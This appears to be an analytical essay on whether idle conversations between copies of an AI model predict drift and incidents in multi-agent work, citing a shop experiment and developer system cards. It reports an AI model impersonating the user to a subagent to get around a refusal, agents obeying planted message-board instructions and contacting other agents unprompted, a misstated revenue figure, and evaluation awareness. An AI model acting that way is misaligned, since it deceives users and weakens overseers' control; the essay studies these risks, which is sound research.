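However, the evidence from the shop has large gaps. Anthropic doesn't say how many nights went this way, which of the two models was running, or whether the conversations affected later decisions about prices or refunds.

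### What work adds to a conversation

The opposing case is that work interrupts the feedback that drives drift. Suppose that a share w of what an instance responds to comes from outside, and that this material contains none of the trait in question. The straight-line rule becomes

x(t+1) = a + s·(1 − w)·x(t).

With a = 0 and s = 1.1, the trait grows by 10% per turn when w is zero and shrinks once w exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A little neutral outside material is therefore enough to settle a conversation that would otherwise escalate, and most jobs supply far more than that.

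Some of this material is feedback from people, who can know things that neither copy brings up. In one case, an employee asked the shop to agree in advance on a January price for a large amount of onions. Cash, the second copy, called the idea "Brilliant!" and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 each, and Claudius saw no problem either. Then another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions, and Cash canceled the plan.

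Feedback can also reinforce the model's own bias. For example, customers who keep asking for discounts give a lenient agent more reasons to be lenient. In the rule, outside material with trait level o adds s·w·o to every turn, which raises the resting point.

Agreement is less likely to change a tool result, such as a failed software test or a bank balance, than another agent's reply. Tool results can contradict what the agents have been telling each other, but only if an agent checks them. In its message about discipline, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 toward a target of $15,000 and said that $12,287.25 remained. A calculator would have given the correct figure, $12,350.80. An agent can also misread an accurate result, as the instances on the shared server did when they mistook a stopped program for sabotage.

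A fixed format limits what one instance can pass to another. A subagent that must return only file names and line numbers cannot add compliments. Stricter instructions also weakened the attractors in relays. In its research on multi-agent systems, Anthropic found that agents can work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals. The shop's third agent, Clothius, had the separate job of making T-shirts and other merchandise, and Anthropic thinks this clear division of roles helped make it a more successful addition than Cash.

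Messages can look structured and still drift, though. The messages about transcendence had headings, check marks and a list of metrics. A form that accepted only revenue figures matching the shop's records would have rejected "infinite pipeline."

Finally, a stopping point ends the exchange before a slight tendency can grow much. A trait that grows by 10% per turn has only about doubled after seven turns, which is about when the Claude Opus 4 instances that could leave did so. Claudius and Cash apparently had no stopping point, and one "final" message led to another.

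Ordinary delegation has more of these safeguards than the shop had at night:

| Arrangement | Feedback from people | Tool results | Fixed format | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open self-conversation | None | Usually none | None | The script's turn limit |
| Coding subagent | Usually none while it works | Files, searches and tests | If the brief sets one | When it returns its result |
| Claudius and Cash, by day | Customers and staff | Stock, prices and suppliers | Procedures for new product requests | None apparent in their channel |
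| Claudius and Cash, overnight | Little or none | Available, but perhaps unused | None that restrained the content | None apparent |

A coding subagent works without a human in the loop, but its job is narrow and ends. Two long-lived agents with a shared channel and no pending work most closely resemble an open-ended conversation. Open-ended conversations should therefore predict their behavior better than that of a subagent searching for a faulty line of code.

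### Whether a night's drift lasts into the day

If agents alternate between busy and idle periods, whether drift builds up from day to day depends on the balance between the two. Suppose half of what an agent responds to comes from outside while it is working, and none does while it is idle. With s = 1.1 and a = 0, each working turn multiplies the trait by 0.55 and each idle turn multiplies it by 1.1. One working turn undoes slightly more than six idle turns, so a day with 40 working turns would cancel a night of about 250 idle turns.

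The agents could still reach an extreme before morning, since a faint trait growing at that rate needs only about thirty idle turns to get there. Returning to work would weaken the trait, but it wouldn't undo anything the agents had done in the meantime. The damage therefore depends on what they can do unsupervised. Claudius had no access to a payment interface and had to ask a human before buying anything, which limited the damage it could do overnight.

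The calculation also assumes that the agents' daytime replies respond to the new material. They may not always do so, since inherited histories pulled some models off their goals in the stock-trading test, and an agent that saves notes at night may read them the next day.

The shop's records could show whether drift in the overnight conversations affected Cash's decisions. Researchers could compare mornings after an all-night conversation with mornings after a quiet night. A higher approval rate for lenient requests after the long conversations would indicate that the drift had affected the business, while a rate of 89% on both would indicate that it hadn't. The requests would need to be similar, since a busy evening might lead to both a quiet night and more complaints. An experiment could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which nights the channel stays open and sending the agents the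 same set of requests each morning.

Instructions can also suppress the nightly drift. Anthropic eventually stopped most of Cash's spiritual rambling with "more aggressive prompting." Bowman said that bliss was the default outcome for the models Anthropic had studied, especially Claude Opus 4, but that a prompt steering the conversation elsewhere could prevent it. This supports the view that drift depends heavily on the setting. But someone had to notice the problem first, and a slow rise in refunds would be harder to notice than messages about eternal transcendence in capital letters.

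### What developers test

Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reported on self-conversations, but the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists no section on them. The June card's welfare assessment covers interviews, preferences and apparent emotion in training, deployment and audits. It places three multi-agent tests under capabilities, two of them based on benchmarks for web research and programming. The July card for Claude Opus 5 follows the same pattern.

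A performance test can detect drift that makes a team fail. It would miss agents that finish the program but ignore a restriction, unless the scoring included that restriction. It also gives the agents a clear goal, and drift should be weakest when they have one.

The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports about 4,100 sessions per model in which an investigator model probed the target's behavior in simulated scenarios. Anthropic describes the coverage of multi-agent scenarios and very long tasks as relatively thin. The investigator also plays any other agents in a scenario, and Anthropic warns that this may not reproduce realistic dynamics between agents. Because the investigator is trying to draw out bad behavior, it won't necessarily respond as a copy of the target would. Both limitations apply to long exchanges between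 copies, where drift has the most room to build up.

Monitoring of Anthropic's internal use shows more directly how instances behave at work. In one case, a subagent refused to post a code review because the request came from another agent rather than the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent and wrote to it in the user's name, claiming that the user had written the review and wanted no further confirmation. The user had only written "post." An automatic permission check blocked the command.

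Attempts like this to get around safety checks occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic thinks the model may be slightly more prone than Mythos 5 to distort what the user wants when it briefs subagents, but changes to its safeguards and subagent instructions could explain the difference. An open-ended conversation would not have revealed this problem, because it requires a user, an approval and a subagent that refuses.

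Anthropic's November card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, may go further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discusses one of the card's alignment sections under the heading "The Anti-Swarm," which suggests that Anthropic tested groups of agents. Mowshowitz found few surprises in the card's welfare assessment, the part of earlier cards that contained the self-conversations.

OpenAI tests whether agents with separate tasks contact each other without being asked. On difficult hacking exercises, 43% of a sample of runs by the older GPT-5.6 Sol included speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was under 4%, and it arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of cases.

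In another test, OpenAI gave each model a browsing task with no internet connection but with access to a simulated message board. Messages on the board encouraged the models to act improperly, such as by disclosing private information. Both models almost always found the board. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behavior, so the rates don't show how often it occurs in normal use.

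These results further support the warning. An agent that gets stuck on its task may seek out other agents, so an unplanned conversation could begin inside a working system. But the messages on the board were already there when the test began, so the test measures how readily a model engages with messages and obeys them, not what would develop if another agent kept replying. OpenAI also notes that these measurements don't cover contact between agents working for the same user in Codex, its coding tool, although it had seen such contact in internal testing.

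### What would show that conversations predict incidents

A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast the outcome people care about. Open conversations would be a useful warning if models that drift more in them also cause more incidents when copies of the same model work together. Checking this would require a drift score and an incident rate for each of many models. Since the June card, the contents lists of Anthropic's cards have shown no section that would supply drift scores.

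The two measurements also need to concern related traits. Growing gratitude might predict excessive refunds, but there is little reason to expect it to predict sabotage. In Anthropic's tests, most conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.6 dwindled to exchanges of single emoji, yet copies of that model fought for hours on the shared server. Copies of Mythos Preview talked in circles about being unable to stop, but most of their conflicts on the server ended within two hours. Two models are too few to show whether conversations predict behavior at work, and neither comparison pairs related traits. A better test would start conversations with a mild disagreement, measure how hostile they become and compare that with sabotage at work.

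The number of models matters as much. If ten models showed a correlation of 0.5 between drift and incidents, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.19 to 0.86, so the true correlation could easily be zero. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% probability takes about 29 models. Successive versions of Claude share much of their training, so 29 of them would provide less information than 29 unrelated models.

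Drift and incidents could also be correlated only because newer models have less of both. If each has a correlation of −0.7 with release date and they are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other will be 0.49. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare models of similar age, or check whether drift still predicts incidents after accounting for release date and developer. They should also check whether the drift score improves on a forecast from ordinary tests of single replies, which cost less to run.

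Incidents are rare enough that only developers can easily count them. If one completion in 10,000 contained an incident, a researcher who collected 1,000 completions would have a 90% chance of seeing none. A developer with a million completions would see about 100 incidents, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic found that in 43% of audit transcripts, readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that this doesn't show how much the awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. Open-ended conversations may be especially likely to raise this suspicion, because telling two instances that they have complete freedom looks more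 like an experiment than a job.

Simulated work avoids some of these difficulties. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated the model's use on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and labeled the misbehavior. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for the more serious kinds than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI treats this more as evidence about risk inside the company than about outside use, but it can check the forecast against what the model later does there. Researchers could use the same method to simulate pairs of copies that share a channel, stopping the orders for twelve hours in some runs and continuing them in others. The difference in incidents between the two sets of runs after the orders resumed would measure how the idle time affected the work.
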